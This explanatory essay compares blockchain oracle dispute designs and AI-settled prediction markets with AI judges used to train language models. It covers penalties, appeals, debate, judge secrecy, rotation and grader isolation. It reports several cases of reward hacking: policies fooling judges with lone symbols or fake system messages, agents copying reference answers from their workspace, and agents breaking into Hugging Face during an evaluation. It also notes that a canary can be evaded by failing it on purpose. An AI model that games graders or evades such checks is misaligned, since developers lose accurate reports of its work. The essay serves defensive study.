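In the post's example, ETH is worth $3,000 and a manipulator wants the oracle to report $1,500. The manipulator deposits 0.1 ETH and 150 USDC, which implies that price. Anyone can then buy the deposited ETH for 150 USDC or sell 0.1 ETH for the deposited USDC. A disputer buys the ETH, which is worth $300, and makes $150 at the manipulator's expense.

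The disputer must also report a new price with a deposit 1.5 times as large, here 0.15 ETH and 450 USDC. That restarts a ten-second timer. If nobody trades against the new report in that time, the oracle adopts $3,000 and the disputer gets the deposit back. A manipulator who keeps disputing must deposit more each time, and after ten disputes the deposit is about 58 times the original. The designer can cap this growth so that honest disputers don't run out of money.

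Each new reporter pays the previous one a fee. If the fee is 1%, nobody profits from correcting an error smaller than that, so a manipulator can push the price slightly off. If the fee is very low, ordinary price movements keep triggering disputes and the oracle takes longer to settle. Censorship is a larger weakness, because an attacker who can keep other people's transactions out of the blockchain for ten seconds can get a false price accepted. Disputers also judge a report by prices elsewhere, so the design offers less protection when someone has manipulated those markets too.

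The design settles disputes through a trade instead of a judge, which is possible because a token's value does not depend on what the oracle reports. Nobody can trade on an AI judge's verdict, so when one is disputed, someone has to decide who is right.

### What a policy can forfeit

A policy owns nothing, so it cannot post a bond. Developers can only lower its reward when they catch a bad answer. This is weaker than a fine because a proposer who knows the rules may be deterred before lying even once, while a policy usually learns from penalties only after receiving them.

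In finance, a large fine can make up for rare checks. If inspectors catch 1% of cheats, a fine of more than a hundred times the gain makes cheating unprofitable. A large penalty doesn't make up for rare audits under GRPO, the training algorithm in most of the earlier experiments. In the earlier example, the only accepted answer in a group of eight was a bluff, with an advantage of about 2.5. If an audit catches the bluff, its advantage becomes about −2.5 whether the developers subtract 2 points or 100, because the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which grows with the penalty. The average advantage of bluffing therefore turns negative only if audits catch more than half of the bluffs, however large the penalty.

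Penalties are even less effective once the habit has spread. If all eight answers are the same accepted bluff and an audit catches one, that answer gets −2.5 and the other seven get about 0.35 each. These sum to zero, so training puts no net pressure on the bluff. Developers could avoid this by penalising every answer in the group that used the bluff, but they would have to check all of them. Leaving out the division would restore the effect of a large penalty, but then a single audit could dominate an update.

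A bond only gives people who already know the truth a reason to reveal it. On Polymarket, thousands of strangers may know who won an election, but outsiders don't watch an AI model's training. Developers would therefore have to reward another model for finding errors, and someone would have to decide whether its objections were correct.

### An appeals system for training

The August 2026 essay that takes the legal system as its model offers the most detailed design for an appeals process, though it calls the design speculative. It first lets the agent object to impossible tasks, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, where cheating is otherwise the only way to earn a reward. The agent could stop and appeal against either the task or the judge.

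An appeal would have to contain evidence that someone else can check, such as proof that a required file is missing, or one precise question whose answer would let the work continue. A judge using little computing power would decide easy cases and pass difficult ones to judges using more, with a human as the final judge. If the appeal succeeded because the task was impossible, the attempt would start again. If the task was only ambiguous, the developers could leave it out of training.

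The policy must also state how likely its appeal is to succeed. The Brier rule scores that estimate as

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A policy that states 90% scores 0.01 if the appeal succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 90% gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, while stating 30% gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest average score.

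A bond shows only that a disputer is more than two-thirds sure, and people who are less sure don't dispute. The Brier rule can reveal any level of confidence, so the higher judge can decide which appeals deserve more attention. But the rule rewards accurate forecasts, whether or not the appeals are useful. A hopeless appeal with a stated success probability of zero gets a perfect score, while an uncertain but reasonable appeal gets a worse one. A policy that never appeals avoids the penalty altogether.

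The essay proposes two ways to discourage a policy from staying silent when it should object. At random moments, the training system would make the policy estimate the chance of an appeal, and penalise it if the estimate was high but it had not appealed. Developers would also plant impossible tasks and penalise the policy for not objecting. A policy might learn to recognise planted tasks, so the essay proposes using the random checks as well.

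After finishing a task, the policy would write a confession listing any reward hacking, and the first judge would write its own report. Each would also predict what the other had found. A separate higher judge would examine any disagreement. If the policy had confessed to something the first judge missed, that judge would lose reward and the trick would go into an archive for future checks. The reward for confessing must not affect the training of the answer itself, or the policy would learn to cheat and then confess.

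When both reports find nothing wrong, most answers would pass, but a small random share would get an expensive audit. Without audits, nobody would notice if the policy and the first judge had developed the same blind spot.

### When the last judge is wrong

The essay's own main objection is that the higher judge can also make mistakes. More computing power, an archive of past tricks and the ability to rerun an attempt make that judge harder to fool, but a policy that fools it still gets the reward. Good Brier scores don't solve this, since they measure only how well a model predicts the higher judge's rulings. If that judge always accepts a certain false claim, a well-calibrated policy will make that claim confidently.

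The problem may be serious, because some of the evasion that Wong and colleagues found also worked on monitors that were not used in training. Some of the evasion learned against a lower judge could therefore also work on a higher judge built from a similar model.

Random audits by people would be more independent, and they may work better as an alarm than as a punishment. Each type of worthless answer that took over in Lyu's main runs had collected 234 to 804 rewards before taking over, so people auditing a random 1% of accepted answers would have seen about two to eight examples on average. At the lower end, they would have had a 10% chance of seeing none. Auditing at this rate would have taken at most about 768 audits per run. Developers would have had to investigate after a single discovery, because lowering a few rewards would not have stopped the policy.

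Any careful reader would have spotted those answers, but people may miss subtler errors, such as a medical answer that only partly meets a requirement.

### Evidence from debates and confessions

Debate is meant to help a judge find errors it couldn't find alone. Two models argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, much as a disputer does. The essay suggests such a debate between the policy and the judge whenever an appeal is hard to decide.

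Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. AI judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues also found that year that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the opponent matters more than the extra explanation.

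These results are encouraging because optimising against a judge usually makes its verdicts less reliable. But the story questions had known answers, and in Khan's experiment the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Many disputes in training would lack such evidence. Neither experiment used the debates' verdicts to train a model for other work, which would give the model thousands of training steps to find arguments that the judge wrongly accepts.

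In a 2025 test, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with confessions, which are reports on its own behaviour, and rewarded them separately for honesty. The model often admitted to misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and training improved its honesty modestly. But another model graded the confessions, so a model trained this way might eventually learn which admissions that grader scores highly.

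Nobody appears to have published a training run that combines appeals, confessions, a separate higher judge and random audits, so it is unknown how many false appeals such a system would attract, or whether human auditors could keep up with difficult appeals.

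## Should the judge be public and fixed, or hidden and changing?

After disputes like the one over Zelensky's suit, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed settling bets with an AI judge that everyone can inspect in advance. Two years earlier, Vitalik Buterin had warned that if people can inspect a judge, they can also practise fooling it. Both were writing about blockchains, but developers who train models against an AI judge face a similar choice.

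### Hall's case for a public judge

In a January 2026 article for a16z crypto, Hall proposed that whoever creates a prediction market should name the exact version of the language model that will settle it, along with the exact prompt. The blockchain would record both before betting opened, so nobody could change them later. At settlement, the model would read the permitted sources and its answer would decide who got paid.

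Hall sees a model's main advantage over UMA's token holders as that it holds no bets and can't be bribed. He accepts that it will make mistakes, but says "the model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders who know its tendencies can allow for them in the prices they pay.

Hall also concedes that someone could plant false stories in the sources the model reads. The result of one market on territory in Ukraine depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited. He recommends using several independent sources and trying AI judges on small bets first.

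Hall's argument has to be judged on its merits, but he isn't a neutral party. He works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in prediction markets. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that one of the firm's investments is Gensyn, which runs a market that AI models settle.

### Buterin's objection

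In *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (2024), Buterin argued that both open and closed models are risky as judges. An attacker can download an open model and test inputs in private until one fools it. With a closed model, everyone has to trust whoever runs it, and even if the weights are hidden, someone who can query the model without limit can find its weaknesses from its answers.

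Hall's proposal has this problem even if the model's weights are secret. If a market names a commercial model and publishes the prompt, anyone can pay to run that prompt on that model as often as they like. Hall calls planting a story costly and uncertain, but a manipulator who can test a story this way knows beforehand whether it would change the verdict. They would still have to get it into a source that the model reads, so Hall's advice to use several good sources remains sound.

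Buterin suggested restricting queries to the model. This makes rehearsal harder, but it also stops honest traders from testing the judge before they bet, and someone has to control access. He also suggested cryptographic proofs, which can show that a verdict came from a particular hidden model without revealing its weights. Producing such a proof takes much more computing power than running the model, and the proof shows only that nobody swapped the model, not that the model is fair.

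Another of his remedies is to publish the model after a delay. People could then check old verdicts, but only after the winners had been paid. Manipulators could also study the published model for weaknesses that its successor might share.

ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* describes his September 2025 warning that if an AI allocates funding, people will plant instructions in as many places as they can telling it to send them all the money. Buterin preferred an open market in which different people enter competing models and a human jury evaluates them. A manipulator would then have to fool several models, and outsiders would have a reason to expose a bad model.

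Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, replied that some questions, such as which public project most deserves money, may never have a correct answer to check against. He also expected developers to solve the problem of planted instructions fairly quickly.

### Would a fixed judge give the same verdict twice?

Hall's plan assumes that fixing the model and the prompt also fixes the verdict. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With rounding to four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds each 0.4 in turn, but 1,001 if it adds the two 0.4s first. The chips that run language models do thousands of calculations at once, in an order that can vary. A tiny difference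 can change one word of the answer, which may change everything after it. A trader who lost could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions three times each, which gives some idea of how often verdicts vary. Alibaba's Qwen Max was fully consistent on 96% of the questions, DeepSeek V3.1 on 88% and GPT-4o on 64%. Rounding may not be the main cause, since the models could search the web and may have found different pages each time.

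Developers can remove the variation that rounding causes in a model's outputs. According to Bankless, a system called EigenAI produced identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs, with little loss of speed. Everyone who runs or checks the model must use the same type of chip, and custom software forces the calculations into a fixed order. Disputes work much as they do in an optimistic oracle, except that independent checkers settle them by repeating the calculation.

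A public, fixed judge protects traders from an operator who lies about the model's output. It doesn't protect them from a manipulator and may help one, because an input that produced the wrong verdict in rehearsal is certain to produce it again.

### Where AI judges settle bets now

Gensyn opened its market, Delphi, in April 2026. Anyone can create a bet there and choose the AI model that will settle it. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes two main options. A commercial model is quick and handles many kinds of question, but nobody can reproduce its verdict exactly. An open model running in Gensyn's own software is slower but produces a receipt that anyone can use to repeat the calculation.

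The receipt doesn't show that the judge had the right facts. Martin Gaspar explains in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, written for the trading firm FalconX, that when the judge is an open model, the bet's creator collects the data by hand and adds it to the prompt. According to Gensyn, creators also put up the initial money for a bet and keep a position in it, so the person who supplies the judge's evidence may gain from a particular answer. Other people can compare that evidence with the named sources, but the receipt can't by itself reverse a payout.

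If the creator doesn't settle a bet within 24 hours of its close, traders receive what their shares were worth at the closing price, so the market price becomes the oracle. Gensyn's chief executive told The Block that Delphi is meant for niche bets that larger platforms would never offer. Niche markets tend to be thinly traded and cheap to move.

In a test version of Delphi, Gensyn found that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, so it now gives creators templates. It doesn't appear to have published figures on how often Delphi's judges are right or how often traders contest their verdicts.

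Polymarket, which is far larger, relies on proposals and disputes. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes the contract that connects the second version of Polymarket to UMA's oracle. UMA has built an AI bot that researches Polymarket questions and posts its answers publicly. According to UMA (2025), as of July 2025 the bot only ran alongside the human proposers and put no money at risk.

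The bot rejects its own answer if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance that the opposite is true. This probably catches many errors, because traders often know the result by then. But a mistaken or manipulated price could also block a correct answer.

### How accurate they are

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system built on GPT-4o gave the right answer for 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It was right on 99.7% of sports questions but 84.3% of political ones. It did worst on questions that involved the order of events or counting, such as how many times someone posted about a subject in a given month.

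*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models discussed their answers, because some that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confidently wrong.

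All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. The overall figure implies that the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. The study recommends settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people. That would nearly halve the human work, but one in 47 automatic payouts would be wrong.

The models in Wen and colleagues' test matched UMA's final ruling in up to 89.6% of the disputed cases. This figure measures agreement with UMA, so a model would have counted as correct on the Ukraine minerals deal if it repeated UMA's doubtful ruling.

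Newer models would probably do better, since these tests used small or older ones. A bigger limitation is that nobody was trying to fool the models. Huang and Lyu showed that a maths judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept a lone symbol as an answer. Similarly, we can learn little from a judge's high accuracy on past bets about how it would handle evidence planted to fool it.

### Why secrecy does little in training

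Restricting queries could protect a judge that settles bets, but training requires querying the judge. Each of Lyu's runs sent the judge 76,800 answers. The policy never sees the judge's weights, so keeping them secret doesn't change what the policy can learn.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies on school maths problems against judges that stayed fixed. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters, tested on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

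| Judge | Answers accepted, before training | Answers accepted, after 150 steps | Answers correct, before training | Answers correct, after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

When an exact checker replaced the judge, the same policy ended at 32%. The weaker judges therefore explain the large falls in accuracy, but not the lack of improvement with the best judge. A larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points with the exact checker on a bigger test, but showed no clear gain with any judge.

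The best judge in the table limited the damage but was still exploitable. Its false-positive rate on the small policy's training answers rose from 16% to 47%. The errors it accepted were often hard to spot. In one answer, the larger policy made no mistakes until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

### Changing the judge during training

A prediction market can't change its judge halfway through without being unfair to people who have already placed bets. Developers don't owe the policy that consistency, so they can change the judge whenever it starts to fail.

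*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy. With the fixed model, the training score jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120, while accuracy on a maths test fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, accuracy kept improving and ended at 58.05%. Updating prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was barely higher than the peak with the fixed model, so developers who had known when to stop training could have got almost the same result without updates.

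Updates also need reliable information about which answers are good. In *Cooper*, this came from a rule-based checker that could confirm correct maths answers, but no such checker is available for advice or stories. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) warns that a reward model updated on a corrupted reward will learn to reward the hack. Freezing the reward model avoids this, but in one of the paper's test environments the policy exploited the frozen model too.

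The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that human preference data is still necessary, because judges trained only on signals they generate themselves often fail. It also warns that a policy and its judge can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

Keeping an updated judge stable takes extra work. *CoRe* (2026) trains a reward model together with a video generator, using real videos as the standard of quality. The reward model needs five to ten updates for each update of the generator. A generated video can match a real one's score without matching its quality, so the method also has to keep the generator's output close to real videos in other ways.

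A changing judge also makes scores hard to compare. In *Cooper*, the updated reward model's scores stayed around 0.5 throughout training, even as accuracy rose. The policy could still learn from the order of the scores, but the developers couldn't use their level to see whether the policy was improving.

### Changing only the penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the reward model fixed and changed a list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model checked 32 recent answers and their scores for bad patterns that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checked every answer against the list, and each match lowered the answer's score by half a point. A penalty came off the list once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

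They tested this on counselling conversations and short stories. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither pattern would matter much in a single answer, so a judge that scores one answer at a time may never penalise it.

| Task and training method | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
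|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and reduced but didn't eliminate the later decline. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Similarly, in the runs where Lyu's team blocked one type of bad answer, the policy soon switched to another. A changing list can cover new habits as they appear, but a second model has to check every answer and may have flaws of its own.

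### Keeping a judge out of training

Developers who change the training judge need a fixed measure of progress. Baldo's team used outside benchmarks, and Yang's team used occasional grades from Claude.

The examples used to evaluate a judge also need to be separate from those used to tune it. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until it matched human ratings 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time.

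A separate judge also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they compare 100 equally good versions of a policy, and each score has a random error of about one point. The winner's score will typically be about 2.5 points too high. A final check therefore needs a judge, or human graders, that were not used to choose the model. Even then, the judge may share flaws with the one used in training, as the spare monitors in Wong's experiments did.

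### Taking turns

Rotating several judges may not stop a policy from learning to exploit one of them. Direct evidence is scarce, but the expected-advantage formula that Lyu and colleagues used shows how this could happen. Suppose three judges take turns, and each accepts 20% of all answers to a set of hard problems. One judge accepts a certain type of bad answer 90% of the time, while the other two always reject it. With the flawed judge, such an answer has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, where 0.4 is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. With each of the others, its advantage is −0.2 ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. The total over three turns is 0.75, so training still makes the bad answer more common.

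The total would be negative only with at least four sound judges for every flawed one. Requiring all three judges to accept each answer would stop this type completely, because one approval couldn't offset two rejections, but it would mean running three judges per answer instead of one. Rotation also makes scores jump whenever a stricter or more lenient judge takes over, so real changes in the policy are harder to notice.

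### Benchmarks

Keeping the judge secret is more useful when it grades finished models for a public ranking than when it gives rewards during training, because contestants get few attempts. If a benchmark allows ten entries and returns one average score for each, a contestant sees only ten scores, while a model in training gets a reward for every answer.

The organisers would have to hide both the model and the prompt, or contestants could run their own copy of the judge and practise on it. Even practising on a different judge might help if it shared some of the hidden judge's flaws. Contestants would also have to trust the organisers, since they couldn't check their own grades.

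Buterin's delayed publication works better for benchmarks than for bets. The organisers could publish each judge after its round and use a new one for the next. Contestants could then check their grades, and the organisers could correct the ranking, which is easier than recovering a payout made on a blockchain. To compare rounds, the organisers could keep all the old answers and regrade them with the new judge.

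Keeping the judge secret is harder to defend when people bet on the ranking. *What is Delphi?* describes an earlier version of Gensyn's market, where people bet on which AI model would do best on a benchmark graded by a judge model. Publishing that judge would let bettors see how the models would be graded, but it would also help contestants train their models specifically to score well with it.

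## How are the judge's inputs and outputs protected?

Hiding a judge or replacing it regularly doesn't help if someone can change its evidence or its verdict. The lone symbols that earned rewards in Lyu's experiments exploited a flaw in the judge, so a better judge would have rejected them. But even a perfect judge will pass an agent that has copied the answer key, because the copied answer is the expected one. Price oracles have a similar problem. Eisenberg had to buy MNGO to change its price, but someone who can forge a price report doesn't need to trade.

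### Bonzo Lend: an invalid signature

Oracle services usually sign their price reports. The service computes a signature from the report and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing one digit of the price makes the signature invalid, so a contract can safely accept a signed report delivered by a stranger.

Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera blockchain, relied on a contract from the oracle company Supra to check the signatures on price reports. According to Bonzo's preliminary incident report, summarised in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth about $3.50, on 10 July 2026 and submitted a report that overstated their price roughly a trillionfold. The report's signature was obviously invalid, but Supra's contract accepted it because of a flaw. Within seconds, the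 attacker borrowed about $9.05 million without stealing a key or moving the market price of SAUCE.

A correct price arrived 45 minutes later, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. Supra has since fixed its contract. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*, Bonzo will reimburse its users with support from the Hedera Foundation.

The security firm QuillAudits recommends checking every collateral price against a second source. Even a crude limit on price increases would have been enough here, since a contract can reject a trillionfold rise without an accurate estimate of the token's value.

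### Ostium: valid signatures on false prices

Five days later, the perpetual exchange Ostium lost $23.75 million to false price reports that carried valid signatures. According to the exchange's post-mortem, as described in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), an attacker gained access to Ostium's systems outside the blockchain and used them to submit false bitcoin prices. Trading against those prices produced artificial profits, which the exchange paid from a vault funded by other users. In a first test, a $100 position made a profit of about $898.

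Ostium had separated the job of signing price reports from the job of forwarding them to its contracts. Separating duties is meant to stop anyone from completing a sensitive action alone, but according to Galaxy's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door*, the attacker had obtained legitimate credentials for both roles.

Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts. The security firm Zellic had reviewed the exchange's code in early 2024, according to Zellic's *Ostium Labs*, but a code review can't show who will later gain access to the servers that supply the prices.

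The attacker never had to move the real price of bitcoin, so the enormous cost of doing that didn't protect Ostium. Because the bitcoin market is so large, other reliable prices were available. Comparing each report with an independent feed would probably have exposed the false ones, unless the attacker controlled that feed too.

Separation worked better for traders' collateral. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that Ostium held the collateral in separate contracts, which the attack did not directly affect. Ostium's automated monitoring eventually blocked further withdrawals, and trading resumed on 23 July.

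### What more signers add

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the rightful owner used the key or that the price is accurate.

Requiring several signatures makes one stolen key less useful, but the benefit depends on break-ins being independent, just as the benefit of a panel of judges depends on the judges being independent. Suppose each of three operators has a 5% chance of a break-in during a year, and a report needs two signatures. The chance that attackers can forge a report is about 0.7% if the break-ins are independent, but still 5% if all three operators keep their keys on the same server.

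KelpDAO, a crypto project, relied on a single verifier to confirm messages when it was attacked. OpenZeppelin concludes that requiring a second, independent verifier would have stopped the attack, because compromising the first one's infrastructure would no longer have been enough. It also passes on advice to choose operators that no single entity controls, and to treat any mismatch between their data as a possible attack.

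One person may be able to supply all the signatures a system requires. Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* describes a bug that let one oracle operator sign the same message from several addresses and so provide the required number of signatures alone. That operator could have published any bitcoin price. Anyone could become an operator by buying and staking enough of the project's tokens, with no waiting period.

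Independent signers are easier to find than independent judges, because a protocol can choose operators with different owners, staff and servers, and can check most of these differences before relying on them. But independent signers can all accurately report the same false data from a shared source.

### The Ukraine map market

In November 2025, people on Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market, and that a "Yes" bet could return up to 33,000% profit. Shortly before the market settled, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket paid out on "Yes", and the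 advance then disappeared from the map.

ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in a statement that did not mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and cites a source who said the person had been fired. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has publicly proved that the editor meant to influence the bet.

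Signing the map wouldn't have helped if the editor had access to ISW's publishing system, because the false version would have carried a valid signature too. An AI judge that correctly followed instructions to rely on the map would also have answered "Yes".

ISW now marks the map as provisional while its staff are editing it and as final when they finish. A market could wait for the final version, which would give ISW time to notice an unauthorised change. The market could also require a second map to show the same result. ISW objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

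A source can be wrong without any tampering. In his article for a16z crypto, Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. The market relied on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the 13th, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

### When agents can read the answers

AI judges often compare an agent's answer with a stored reference answer. Wahi found that agents reviewing contracts could sometimes read the reference answers, because earlier test results were still in their workspace. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly. Wahi then deleted the old results, removed the agents' file tools and ran the tests again.

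| Test suite | Cases passed with answers within reach | Cases passed in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 47 of 47 | 32 of 47 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Template completeness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Co-employment risk | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |

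These are single runs, though Wahi says that repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case. A bigger problem is that the isolated agents lost their file tools as well as the answers. In four cases, Wahi says, agents without tools kept trying to read files until they ran out of time. Losing the tools may therefore explain some of the difference, but the agent's written reasoning leaves little doubt that copying occurred.

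A mistake in the contract suite exposed the copying. One reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, so no honest agent could pass that case, yet the agents had passed it. Wahi now plants an impossible case, called a canary, in each suite and investigates any perfect score. This can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent found the answers. An agent that recognised the canary could avoid detection by failing it deliberately.

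### Moving the grader out of reach

Coding tests are hard to protect because the grader usually has to run the agent's code, which may then interfere with the tests. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a system called SplitBench that separates running the code from judging the result. In one task, the agent must add a feature to a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench grades it as follows:

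1. The agent works in its own environment and then stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment with no network access.
3. The new environment receives the expression to evaluate, but not the expected answer, and returns whatever the agent's program produces.
4. A separate grader compares the result with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

The agent's code may take over the test environment and report that every test passed, but the grader ignores such reports and looks only for "ace".

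Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks into SplitBench. AI agents did most of the work, at a median cost of about $10 a task. When SplitBench and the original graders judged the same files, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but this was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected the attacks prepared for it.

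In a later, more informative test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the tasks without solving them. It had access to the grading code in half of the attempts, but never to the stored answers. It completed 307 attempts, and 64 passed. None of these exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 47, the original tests were too weak. One test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file containing millions of numbers passed. Another 12 relied on answers that were already public, and three faked the required behaviour. The last two came from errors in converting the tasks, including a comment in the grading code that revealed the answer.

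The researchers had told the model not to try to escape its container, so these results don't show how well the isolation would withstand an attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Simpler precautions can also help. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Restricting the environment cut the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. In one case, OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a folder meant for the grader, but solved the task honestly after Thaman removed the folder.

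Developers also use isolation during training, where a leaked answer would teach the model to copy. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that developers kept hidden test data away from the agent, blocked known ways of finding solutions and excluded confirmed cases of cheating from the training data. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) starts by copying only the expected output files into a new environment for grading. One model then looks for ways to cheat, and another repairs the grader. Repairs made with weaker models also reduced cheating by stronger ones, while agents could still complete most tasks legitimately. The paper warns that a repaired grader can reject valid solutions.

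### Rules that can overrule the judge

Wahi argues that fixed rules should have the final say over an AI judge, partly because better instructions did little to improve one. Four rounds of changes to a code judge's instructions left its agreement with reference ratings between 43% and 46%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 43% to 52%. This is weak evidence that constraints work better than instructions, because the gain was only five of the 54 code repositories and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

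In Wahi's system, one model proposes changes to an agent's instructions and another reviews them. Before the review, a program limits the number of edits and examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format still works. If a change fails any of these checks, the reviewer cannot approve it. After applying a change, the system tests the agent again and reverses the change if the pass rate on the training cases has fallen.

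These safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. The reviewer had approved six of them, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The final check is not fully independent, because in some suites an AI judge decides which cases pass. In one experiment, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that made the judge more likely to pass them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. A rule that reverses only changes that lower the pass rate would have kept this change.

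Fixed rules also can't detect errors in the reference answers. A software bug had labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so an agent lost points for correctly noticing missing tax clauses. As a result, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The judge had relied on a false source, as with the edited map.

Wahi lists three failures that have no rule-based remedy. In one, the judge treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term. In another, it rejected a sound explanation because a standard phrase was missing. Recognising either mistake requires understanding the contract.

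### What isolation can do for a learned judge

Isolation and signatures transfer well to AI judges because they don't depend on knowing what a good answer looks like. A program can block access to an answer key or check a signature whether the task is a sum or a legal summary. A correctly enforced file permission also involves no judgement that a policy could influence, as it could with a monitor used in training.

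Signatures matter more when one organisation runs the judge and another acts on the verdict, as when an AI model settles a bet. When one developer runs both the judge and the training, the verdict may never leave that developer's systems.

The main limit is that isolation can't keep out text aimed at the judge when it is part of the answer, because the judge must read the answer to grade it. A price report contains little more than a number, which a contract can check against a permitted range. SplitBench similarly accepts only outputs in a fixed format. But an essay can contain almost anything, including fake system messages like those in Lyu's experiments.

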